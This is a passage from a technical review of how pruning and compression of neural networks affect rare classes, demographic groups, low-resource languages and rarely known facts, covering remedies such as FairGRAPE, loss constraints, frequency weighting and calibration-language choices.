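Pruning can help rare classes in contrastive learning. This kind of training uses no labels, so engineers can't count the examples in each class or give the rare ones more weight. Jiang and colleagues and, more recently, Liao and colleagues instead use the temporary pruning described earlier, which gives rare examples more influence on training without anyone having to identify them.

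The theory that Liao and colleagues published in February 2026 describes how imbalance affects individual neurons. At first, each neuron grows in the direction of several features, faster for common features than for rare ones. Some neurons then begin to specialize in a single feature, while the others keep responding to a mixture. If r is the frequency of the rarest feature divided by that of the most common, and d is the number of features, a neuron can end up mixing up to d^(1 − r²) features, ignoring constant factors. When all features are equally common, r is 1 and each neuron can specialize in one. With 1,000 features and r = 0.5, a neuron can mix about 178.

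Imbalance also reduces the number of neurons that specialize, so a network must be larger to learn every feature. This is another reason to expect permanent pruning to harm rare classes, because few neurons specialize in a rare feature, and any that pruning removes would be hard to replace.

Temporary pruning counteracts this imbalance. If the method switches off a fraction α of the neurons at each training step, neurons aligned with a rare feature receive updates of order α/d in the theory, while the others receive updates of order α/d².

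In the results reported in earlier sections, the gap between head and tail classes narrowed on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-LT but hardly changed on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

These results don't conflict with the reports of harm, because they come from a different comparison. Compression studies compare a network before and after it permanently loses weights. Liao and colleagues compare two networks that both keep all their weights, one trained with temporary pruning and one without. Their method uses the pruned network's weakness on rare features to guide training. In a compressed network already in use, the same weakness would mean more errors on rare classes.

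Good and colleagues found slightly narrower gaps after mild pruning, and their case is different because their networks stayed pruned. But those networks also had extra training, and the classes were equal in size.

Temporary pruning might still make a network easier to compress later, because its rare features have grown stronger and it has already been trained to work without its smallest neurons. Testing this would require training one network with temporary pruning and one without, permanently pruning both to the same sparsity, and comparing how much recall each loses on its tail classes.

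## Does giving rare classes more weight prevent the harm?

If pruning harms rare classes because they count for little in the loss function, making them count for more should reduce the damage. An engineer can do this when choosing which weights to remove, when retraining the network, or both. Researchers designed most published remedies for demographic groups, but in some experiments each group is also a class.

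If giving rare classes more weight prevents the harm, that doesn't prove rarity caused it, because extra weight can also help a class that is common but hard to classify. Extra weight can also fail when rarity is the cause, because it doesn't make the training examples more varied.

### Keeping each group's share of importance

*FairGRAPE* (Lin, Kim and Joo, 2022) changes how pruning chooses weights. Like SNIP, it scores each weight by multiplying it by the slope of the loss, but it does this separately for each group and squares the result. A group's share of importance is the sum of its scores divided by the sum for all groups.

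FairGRAPE then chooses which weights to keep in each layer, one at a time. At each step it finds the group whose share is furthest below its original share, in relative terms, and keeps the remaining weight with the highest score for that group. Suppose a layer has four weights, with scores of 5, 4, 1 and 0 for a large group and 0, 0, 0 and 2 for a small one. A method that adds up the scores and keeps two weights would keep the first two, which both score 0 for the small group. FairGRAPE would keep the first and the last.

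Lin and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, using MobileNet-V2 at 90% sparsity to predict ethnicity, so each group was also a class. They left out the category "Others". The table shows how many points of recall each class lost:

| Class | Images | Dense recall | Magnitude pruning | SNIP | FairGRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,078 | 92.2% | 9.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Black | 4,526 | 92.5% | 11.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
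| Indian | 3,975 | 83.3% | 41.9 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| Asian | 3,434 | 93.3% | 34.1 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

With magnitude pruning, the two smallest classes lost by far the most recall. The smallest had the highest recall before pruning, so difficulty as measured by recall can't explain its loss. Class size isn't a good explanation either, since there were only about a third more Black faces than Asian ones, yet Black faces lost only a third as much recall.

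Results on FairFace, a dataset with seven ethnic groups of fairly similar size, suggest that a class's difficulty matters more than its size. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning reduced recall on Hispanic faces from 59.6% to 8.6%. Hispanic faces were the second-largest class but had the lowest recall before pruning. Pruning with FairGRAPE instead limited the fall to 12.1 points.

FairGRAPE's advantage comes partly from pruning gradually. On UTKFace, its settings imply about 91 rounds of pruning, each followed by five passes through the data, whereas magnitude pruning was done in one step. Lin and colleagues tested the effects of group scores and repeated rounds on CelebA, using the standard deviation of the accuracy losses for men and women to measure how unequal the losses were. It was 0.42 points for one-step magnitude pruning, 0.34 with group scores in one step, 0.31 with 22 rounds but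 no group scores, and 0.11 with both.

Improving ordinary pruning and retraining may help more than using group scores. Hashemizadeh and colleagues gradually pruned ResNet-34 by magnitude to 99% sparsity on FairFace and retrained it without any correction for groups. The worst-hit class lost 2.1 points more than the network as a whole, compared with 10.7 points in the published FairGRAPE results, at almost the same overall accuracy. The two teams trained their networks differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no reason to prefer FairGRAPE.

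### Why scoring on minority faces appeared to fail

Lin and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They calculated the scores for SNIP and GraSP using only the Black, Asian and Indian faces in UTKFace, leaving out the White faces that make up 46% of the images. The task was to predict gender, so the ethnic groups were subgroups within classes. The table shows the points of accuracy each group lost, and the standard deviation of those losses:

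| Method and faces used for scoring | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, all | 3.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.62 |
| SNIP, non-White only | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.90 |
| GraSP, all | 6.3 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.77 |
| GraSP, non-White only | 6.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 2.31 |
| FairGRAPE | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.78 |

The spread rose for both methods, and Lin and colleagues conclude that simple rebalancing can't solve the problem. With GraSP, however, rebalancing helped all three minority groups by 1.2 to 2.1 points and hurt White faces by less than 0.1. The spread rose because Indian faces, which were already losing the least, gained the most. A hospital or a phone maker would probably prefer the rebalanced GraSP network to the one without rebalancing.

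SNIP is a clearer failure, because Black and Asian faces lost more accuracy than before. One possible reason is that leaving out the largest group doesn't balance the others. The method combines the remaining faces into a single score, so a weight that matters only to Asian faces can rank below weights that matter to all three groups. FairGRAPE avoids this by scoring each group separately. The retraining data also stayed the same, so any imbalance in it remained.

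Chance may also explain the result. A tenth of UTKFace contains about 343 Asian faces, so an accuracy of 84% on them has a standard error of 2 points, more than the 1.5 points that SNIP lost. Lin and colleagues also describe SNIP as computing its scores from one small batch of images, which adds noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against rebalancing, and even weaker evidence about rare classes.

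### Requiring equal losses during retraining

Tran and colleagues change the training instead. Their theory attributes the harm to unequal gradients and curvature across groups, but equalizing these directly took more than ten times as long, so they require every group's average loss to equal the overall average. Training adds a penalty for each group that deviates and raises it for as long as the deviation lasts.

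They applied this constraint to the dense network before pruning, to the pruned network, or to both. Constraining the pruned network often narrowed the gaps more than constraining only the dense one, especially at high sparsity. The table shows results for a small network that predicts ethnicity from UTKFace photographs, with people grouped by age. The gap is the highest age-group accuracy minus the lowest, in percentage points.

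| Sparsity | No constraint: accuracy, gap | After pruning: accuracy, gap | Before and after: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6%, 17.9 | 53.8%, 17.2 | 52.5%, 17.0 |
| 50% | 54.5%, 18.6 | 53.2%, 16.1 | 54.1%, 14.4 |
| 70% | 52.9%, 15.2 | 49.7%, 16.3 | 50.8%, 15.6 |
| 90% | 55.9%, 13.4 | 47.2%, 5.0 | 48.4%, 7.3 |

At 70% sparsity, the constraint lowered accuracy and slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups. At 90%, applying it after pruning narrowed the gap by 8.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 8.7 points. Because overall accuracy must lie between the accuracies of the best and worst groups, the best group lost at least 3.7 points, while the worst gained at most 4.7 and may have lost accuracy. Much of the narrowing therefore came from lower accuracy for the best group.

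The constraint also had little damage to repair in this experiment, because without it the gap was smaller at 90% sparsity than at 30%.

The constraint performed better in experiments with larger networks where the groups were also classes. On UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it narrowed the gaps between classes while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary pruning. The constraint responds to high loss from any cause. Its benefit on CIFAR-10 can't come from correcting for rarity, because the classes there are equal in size.

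### Gains on the training images only

Equal losses may also be the wrong target, because if the dense network was worse on one group, the constraint requires the pruned network to be fairer than the dense one. Hashemizadeh and colleagues instead limit the excess accuracy gap, which is how much more accuracy a group loses from pruning than the network loses overall. After each batch, the training program raises a group's penalty if its gap exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Because one batch may contain very few examples from a small group, the program estimates each group's accuracy from its stored recent predictions.

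They compared this limit with ordinary retraining and with an improved version of the equal-loss constraint. The groups were combinations of ethnicity and gender in UTKFace, and the network was a MobileNet-V2 that predicts ethnicity. The table gives the largest excess gap of any group, in points, averaged over five runs:

| Sparsity and retraining | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, ordinary | 10.0 | 3.1 |
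| 90%, equal losses | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 90%, limit on excess gap | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 92.5%, ordinary | 30.7 | 3.6 |
| 92.5%, equal losses | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| 92.5%, limit on excess gap | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Both remedies worked well on the training images, but on new images the improvements were no larger than the variation between runs. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested, including their own, reduced the disparity on unseen data.

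Memorization could explain this result. If pruning erases memorized images of small groups, and the memorized details are of little use on new images, it would open a large gap on the training images but only a small one on new images. Extra penalties would then make the pruned network relearn those training images without teaching it much about the groups in general. In that case, training accuracy would often overstate how much the loss matters.

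They also treated the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as groups, at 92.5% sparsity. On new images, the largest excess gap was 14.3 points with ordinary retraining, 13.3 with equal losses and 13.8 with the limit. But each class has only 100 test images. If just one of the two networks, dense or pruned, is right on 25 of them, the difference in recall has a standard error of about 5 points. The largest of 100 such random errors would average about 12.5 points even if pruning affected every class equally. The largest gap on CIFAR-100 is therefore too noisy to show whether a remedy works.

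### Weighting classes by their frequency

The most direct test of rarity is in Cygert and Czyżewski's *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021). They trained networks to find and label objects in street scenes from Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 images with eight classes of road users and vehicles. They gradually removed whole filters during training. In some networks, they multiplied each class's part of the classification loss by √(t/f), where f is the share of images that contain the class and t is a constant. A class that appears in 1% of images then gets ten times the weight of one that appears in all of them.

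Trains were the class that the networks detected worst. The table shows their average precision, averaged over five runs:

| Filters removed | Ordinary loss | Loss weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| 30% | 0.186 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.176 | 0.214 |
| 70% | 0.100 | 0.184 |

Weighting hardly helped the dense network, so a better starting point doesn't fully explain its benefit for the pruned ones. At 70%, pruning lowered the average precision for trains by 0.122 with the ordinary loss but by only 0.045 with the weighted one. The drop for buses shrank from 0.063 to 0.034, while the drop for cars, the most common class, grew slightly from 0.018 to 0.021. One would expect this pattern if rare classes suffered because they counted for too little while the network adapted to losing filters.

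The benefit was smaller when Cygert and Czyżewski removed individual weights. At 95% sparsity, pruning lowered average precision for trains by 0.062 with the ordinary loss and by 0.043 with the weighted one. They suggest that a network can accommodate all its classes more easily if pruning doesn't remove entire filters.

On BDD, a larger collection of street scenes, when 70% of the filters were removed, weighting raised the networks' mean average precision from 0.228 to 0.246. Both pruned networks still scored 0.0 on trains, but the dense network had barely learned that class to begin with, scoring 0.0 with the ordinary loss and 0.031 with the weighted one.

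Cygert and Czyżewski tried three strengths of weighting and reported the best, which may exaggerate the benefit. They also note that some classes are harder for reasons other than rarity, such as resembling another class or often being partly hidden. Giving the same extra weight to a common but hard class would show whether the weighting helps because a class is rare or because it is hard.

### Learning what to remove and what to keep

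Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization*, argue that correcting only which weights are kept, or only their values, isn't enough. Their method gives every weight a score between 0 and 1 that determines whether it is kept. It alternates between adjusting the remaining weights and adjusting the scores, accounting for how the weights will change in response. Both steps penalize too large a difference in accuracy between two groups. The penalty scales each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

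On the CelebA hair-color task at 80% sparsity, the method was 6% more accurate than the alternatives tested and had a smaller gap between men and women. Removing the penalty from the scores lowered accuracy and widened the gap. Removing it from the weights also widened the gap but left accuracy about the same. These results support correcting both stages.

The method also needed about 94% fewer training steps than pruning and then retraining with a fairness constraint, although Dai and colleagues didn't measure how long each step took. They tested it only on gender groups in photographs of faces, so their results don't show whether it would protect a class with few examples.

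### Imitating the dense network

Distillation trains a pruned network to reproduce the dense network's probabilities instead of just the correct labels. This might protect rare classes without using class counts. Lin and colleagues cite work by Blakeney and colleagues (2021) as showing that distillation can reduce bias in pruned networks. But Tran and colleagues cite a study by Hosseini and colleagues that found distillation can produce unfair networks.

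Meyer and Wong tested a related idea on CelebA. They used the dense network's probabilities as targets when its prediction was correct and the true label otherwise. They also weighted each image according to p, the probability the dense network assigned to the correct label, rather than the frequency of its class. The weight was θ + (1 − p)^γ, where θ and γ are adjustable. With θ = 0.1 and γ = 2, for example, an image with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.11 and one with p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.59.

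In ResNet-18, the two changes together raised AUC for both men and women, and the gap between them no longer widened as pruning became more severe. The new targets alone helped almost as much as both changes together, and more than the weights alone. Both changes worked better when Meyer and Wong used them in both pruning and retraining than in pruning only.

The method had little or no benefit on photographs of skin conditions, where ordinary pruning hadn't widened the gap between skin tones. Meyer and Wong suggest it may prevent only the bias that pruning adds. If so, an engineer should check whether pruning has harmed a class before trying to repair it.

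### What recent long-tailed studies leave untested

The obvious next experiment is to train networks on long-tailed data with and without class weighting, prune both, and compare the damage to each class. Recent studies come close but don't seem to include that comparison. Khalid and colleagues (2026) used no weighting or resampling in any of their medical networks. Biswas (2026) gave rare classes extra weight in every network, but the weighting couldn't make up for excessive pruning of the first layer. Liao and colleagues studied temporary pruning, which doesn't compress the network.

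The results so far suggest at least two problems. Frequency weighting protected the train class in Cityscapes, which supports the idea that pruning harms a class when it has too little influence on training. Penalties failed on new images, which suggests a shortage of varied examples that no weighting can correct. The equal-loss constraint worked on balanced data, which shows that part of the damage has nothing to do with frequency.

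### What to measure and try first

An engineer with a long-tailed dataset should first measure recall for each class in the dense and pruned networks, on the same new images and over several training runs. Results on the training images can be very misleading, as the UTKFace gaps show. The dense network should get as much retraining as the pruned one.

The easiest remedies change how the network is pruned and retrained. Khalid and colleagues recommend moderate sparsity as the best compromise for medical networks. It makes sense to try this, along with a different way of distributing the removed weights across layers, before adding penalties. When to stop retraining also matters. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues kept the version of a network with the highest overall test accuracy, accuracy at 90% sparsity rose from 79.6% to 81.0%, but the largest excess gap on new images rose from 3.1 to 6.9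 points. The gap varied a lot between runs, but choosing a version by overall accuracy doesn't protect small groups.

If rare classes still lose too much recall, weighting the loss by class frequency is a good next step because it is easy to add and needs only the training labels. Comparing dense and pruned networks, each trained with and without weighting, would show whether weighting protects a class from pruning or just improves its recall whether or not the network is pruned. If weighting restores recall on the training images but not on new ones, the class probably needs more examples.

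## Do compressed language models lose rare languages and rare knowledge first?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, so it has no fixed list of classes with examples to count. But a language, a fact or a type of sentence can still be rare in its training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also includes specialist fields and notes that researchers often define and measure rarity in incompatible ways.

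### Why frequency is hard to know

Many developers don't publish their training text, so researchers have to estimate what is in it. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and English 42.6%, according to Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. English is about 250 times as common in that archive, but developers filter such collections before training on them, so the ratio in the training text may differ. The models in that study also split a Lithuanian sentence into 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, so Lithuanian's share of the tokens overstates its share of the sentences.

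Facts are harder to count, because the same fact can appear in many wordings and several languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated fact frequencies for OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that these frequencies strongly predicted which facts the model could recall. For other models, researchers often use the popularity of a fact's subject instead.

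A language can also be common in the text used at one stage of a model's development and rare at another. Most models first train on a large, general collection of text (pretraining), and some then train on a smaller one for a particular task (fine-tuning). Many pruning methods also use a small sample of text, called calibration text, to help determine which weights to remove.

### Translation into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German

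An early study of pruning and scarce language data is by Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*. They trained separate networks to translate from English into four languages, using magnitude pruning during training. In their main comparison, every network had 200,000 sentence pairs from religious magazines. They tested the networks on sentences that are common in those magazines and on randomly chosen ones, which include more unusual sentences. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

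| Language | Common sentences: dense, 98% sparsity | Loss | Random sentences: dense, 98% sparsity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0, 28.0 | 11.0 (28%) | 28.5, 18.3 | 10.1 (36%) |
| Igbo | 40.3, 30.3 | 10.0 (25%) | 36.7, 26.0 | 10.7 (29%) |
| Hausa | 37.5, 30.1 | 7.4 (20%) | 33.8, 25.0 | 8.8 (26%) |
| German | 36.1, 25.6 | 10.6 (29%) | 23.8, 13.8 | 10.0 (42%) |

Ahia and colleagues conclude that sparsity disproportionately damages the long tail. This is true of the relative losses in all four languages, but the average absolute loss was almost the same for random sentences (9.9 points) as for common ones (9.8 points). The random sentences had lower scores before pruning, so this comparison has the same problem as many comparisons between image classes.

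The experiment also can't show whether compressing a network harms translation into a rare language while preserving translation into a common one, because each network translated into only one language.

Up to 80% sparsity, pruning did little harm and sometimes helped. On text unlike the magazines, such as software documentation, networks at 90% sparsity did better than dense ones in all four languages. With the full 1.9 million German sentence pairs, this advantage disappeared on a test set of everyday sentences.

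Ahia and colleagues suggest that pruning helps by preventing networks from memorizing rare sentences that don't help them generalize. On the least typical German training sentences, BLEU fell from 62.0 for the dense network to 24.9 at 90% sparsity. But it fell even further on the most typical ones, from 78.9 to 28.6, so pruning did not reduce memorization only for rare sentences. On new random sentences of the least typical kind, the pruned network did slightly better than the dense one (23.1 against 22.4). The dense network's memorization was evidently of little use there, unlike the memorization of rare examples in Feldman's theory.

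### Forty languages in one network

Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, came closer to testing the hypothesis, because their languages shared a network. They fine-tuned mBERT, a model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, to find the names of people, places and organizations in 40 languages. During fine-tuning they removed the smallest weights, leaving the embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens) intact. The table averages their F1 scores over languages with the same amount of fine-tuning data:

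| Sentences per language | Languages | Dense | 50% sparsity | 90% | 98% | Loss at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 68.7 | 52.9 | 15.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 11.9 points |
| 5,000 | 3 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 79.1 | 9.1 points |
| 10,000 | 5 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 80.4 | 10.1 points |
| 15,000 | 2 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 12.0 points |
| 20,000 | 24 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 11.8 points |

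Ogueji and colleagues report that the languages with the least data lost the most at high sparsity. This is true of the three languages with 100 sentences (Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba), but there is no clear trend among languages with 1,000 or more.

The dense model's score on a language predicts the loss from pruning better than the amount of fine-tuning data does. At 98% sparsity, the eight languages with the lowest dense scores lost 20.8 points on average, and the other 32 lost 9.5. Three of those eight, Japanese, Thai and Chinese, had 20,000 fine-tuning sentences each, yet they lost 27.5 points on average, far more than the three languages with only 100 sentences each. Thai fell from 80.7 to 42.9. Fine-tuning data is only part of the text the model saw in each language, though, and Thai may have been rare in the pretraining text.

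Moderate pruning slightly improved the scores of 26 of the 40 languages. The languages with the least data had the largest gains, but also the noisiest results. Javanese rose from 76.1 to 85.1 at 50% sparsity, then fell to 75.1 at 70%. Yoruba scored 72.8 in the dense network, dropped below that at both of those levels, and rose to 79.6 at 90%.

Sharing a network with other languages also seems to protect a rare language. When Ogueji and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on Javanese alone, its Javanese score fell from 54.8 to 32.1 at 90% sparsity, but when they fine-tuned it on all 40 languages together, the score fell only from 76.1 to 73.8. Similarly, in the chest X-rays, pruning seemed to reduce performance on a rare disease less if the disease often appeared with a common one.

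### Texts on which pruned and dense models disagree

Hooker and colleagues had looked for images whose usual label changes after pruning, and in 2025 *As easy as PIE* applied their method to text. It covers four English tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and assigning topics to news stories and to scientific abstracts. The researchers pruned two kinds of network, BERT and the older BiLSTM, to between 20% and 99% sparsity. They used eight pruning methods, which select weights by magnitude, by estimated effect on the loss or at random, and remove them either before training or in several rounds. They trained 30 networks for each combination.

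The affected texts were slightly longer and harder to read. In the sentence task with BERT, averaged over the pruning methods, they were up to 2% longer than the average text and had up to 6% more difficult words (those outside a list of 3,000 familiar words). They were also concentrated among the training examples on which the network's early predictions were furthest from the correct answer. Among the examples with the largest such errors, the share that changed label peaked at 80% to 100% in BERT and 70% in BiLSTM. These traits are mainly signs of difficulty, although an unfamiliar word is probably also rare in the training text.

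Class frequency was at most a weak sign of which texts were affected. In the news stories and abstracts, whose topics vary in size, the affected texts came from every topic roughly in proportion to its size, except that the most common topics supplied fewer than their share. Rarer topics were therefore overrepresented among the affected news stories, but damage didn't increase steadily as topics got rarer.

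### How calibration text can make a language rare

Wanda, a widely used method for pruning large language models, multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the size of the input that the weight receives on the calibration text:

score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs over all the calibration tokens. Suppose one weight is 0.8 and its input has size 2 in any language, so its score is always 1.6. Another weight is 0.4, and its input has size 1 on English text but 10 on Lithuanian text. With an English sample, the second weight scores 0.4 and is removed first. With a Lithuanian sample of the same length, it scores 4 and is kept. If the sample is only in English, every other language is therefore a class with no examples when the method chooses which weights to remove.

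Including other languages in the calibration text doesn't fully solve the problem. Choenni and Titov (2025) pruned six models using calibration text in 15 languages, with twice as many samples of English as of any other language. In the Llama models, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, had already risen substantially at 50% sparsity. The increase was especially large in underrepresented languages, which were mostly outside the Indo-European family. Their method, *M-Wanda*, gives higher scores to weights whose inputs differ strongly between languages, and prunes less in layers that process languages similarly. At 50% sparsity, it reduced average perplexity by 2% to 7% compared with Wanda.

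Calibrating in the language a model will be used for improves its text prediction more reliably than its task performance. Kurz, Chen and colleagues pruned Llama-3 8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024). Its Arabic perplexity was 39.1 after calibration in English and 26.3 after calibration in Arabic. But across two models and two pruning methods, calibrating in the language of the test gave the best task score in only 26 of 50 comparisons. Quantizing Llama-3 8B to 4 or 8 bits led to similar conclusions about calibration language.

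Rasymas and Kvedaras found a much larger effect in November 2026. They pruned mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. They scored each expert by the size of its output and the weight the router gives it, averaged over the calibration tokens it receives, and removed the lowest-scoring experts. When the calibration text was in English, removing a quarter of the experts lowered reading comprehension by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English but from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, no better than guessing among four answers.

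Lithuanian calibration removed most of the difference. On average over four models, the loss in Lithuanian was 23.5 points larger than the loss in English with English calibration, and 3.0 points larger with Lithuanian calibration. English comprehension was never significantly worse with Lithuanian calibration, and averaged 2.5 points better across all the tests. The benefit to Lithuanian was even larger when the two calibration texts were translations of the same parliamentary debates, so differences in content don't explain it.

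The likely reason is that Lithuanian depends on fewer experts. In the last layers, eight experts handle 55% to 72% of its routing, compared with 19% to 39% for English, and pruning calibrated on English removes some of the experts Lithuanian relies on. As in Biswas's result with internet traffic, most of the damage came from a choice in the pruning recipe, and a different choice at the same sparsity avoided it.

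### Languages with unequal starting scores

Many comparisons between languages are hard to interpret because the dense model was already worse in the rarer one. Kurz and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B the same factual questions in several languages, without giving it any text to consult. Pruning the model with Wanda, using English calibration data, cut its score from 38.3 to 19.4 in English and from 8.9 to 0.2 in Arabic. The drop in points was more than twice as large in English, but it was about half of the original score, compared with nearly all of it in Arabic. Calibrating in Arabic raised the pruned model's Arabic score only to 0.9.

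Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, reduce this problem by following individual questions. They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, which lowered its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. They then kept only the questions that the dense model had answered correctly in both open and multiple-choice form. The pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer produce it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Lower starting accuracy can't explain that difference, but lower confidence could, because the dense model may have been right by a smaller margin in Swahili.

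The pruned model could still recover many of the answers it had lost. When it could recognize an answer but not produce it, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among the candidates. In Swahili, giving the model one worked example reduced the gap between the dense and pruned versions from 23.5 points to 5.5. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers from the pruned model for each question it had missed, at least one was correct for 59% of the questions in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali.

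Rasymas and Kvedaras similarly checked the small gap that remained after Lithuanian calibration. On questions that the dense model had answered correctly in both languages, removing a quarter of the experts caused more errors in Lithuanian than in English in all eight tests. So Lithuanian seems to be slightly more fragile even when starting accuracy is equal and the calibration text favors it. As with the chest X-rays, the rarer category loses more, but we can't tell from one language whether frequency is the reason.

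### Rare facts

For facts, the best recent evidence points the other way. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three models with 8 to 9 billion weights and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions grouped by the popularity of their subjects. Before compression, the Llama model was about 30 points more accurate on the most popular group than on the other two. For each group, the researchers divided accuracy after compression by accuracy before it.

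By this measure, the least popular facts survived best in almost every test. The contrast was greatest for methods that keep a fixed number of weights in each small block, such as two out of every four. With these methods, the models kept a share of their accuracy that was 22.7 to 39.5 points higher on the least popular facts than on all facts together, and 3.6 to 14.4 points lower on the most popular. Accuracy on popular facts started higher and a smaller share of it remained, so it also fell by more points. Unlike with the translation scores, the result is therefore the same whether drops are measured in absolute or relative terms.

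Three common 4-bit quantization methods changed the balance much less, with every group within 5.3 points of the overall share. But Wu and colleagues didn't compare pruned and quantized models at equal overall accuracy, so the difference may only reflect how much damage each method did. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, the order of the groups was less consistent.

This doesn't show that rarity protects a fact. A model can sometimes guess an obscure athlete's sport without having learned anything about that person, and pruning may leave such guesses intact. The obscure facts that a dense model has learned may also be unusually easy ones, just as a rare class with high recall before pruning is probably easy to recognize. And popularity only approximates frequency in the training text. A more direct test would be to prune an OLMo model and check whether it loses facts more often when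 they are rare in its public training text. Choenni and Titov pruned an OLMo model, but they compared languages, not facts.
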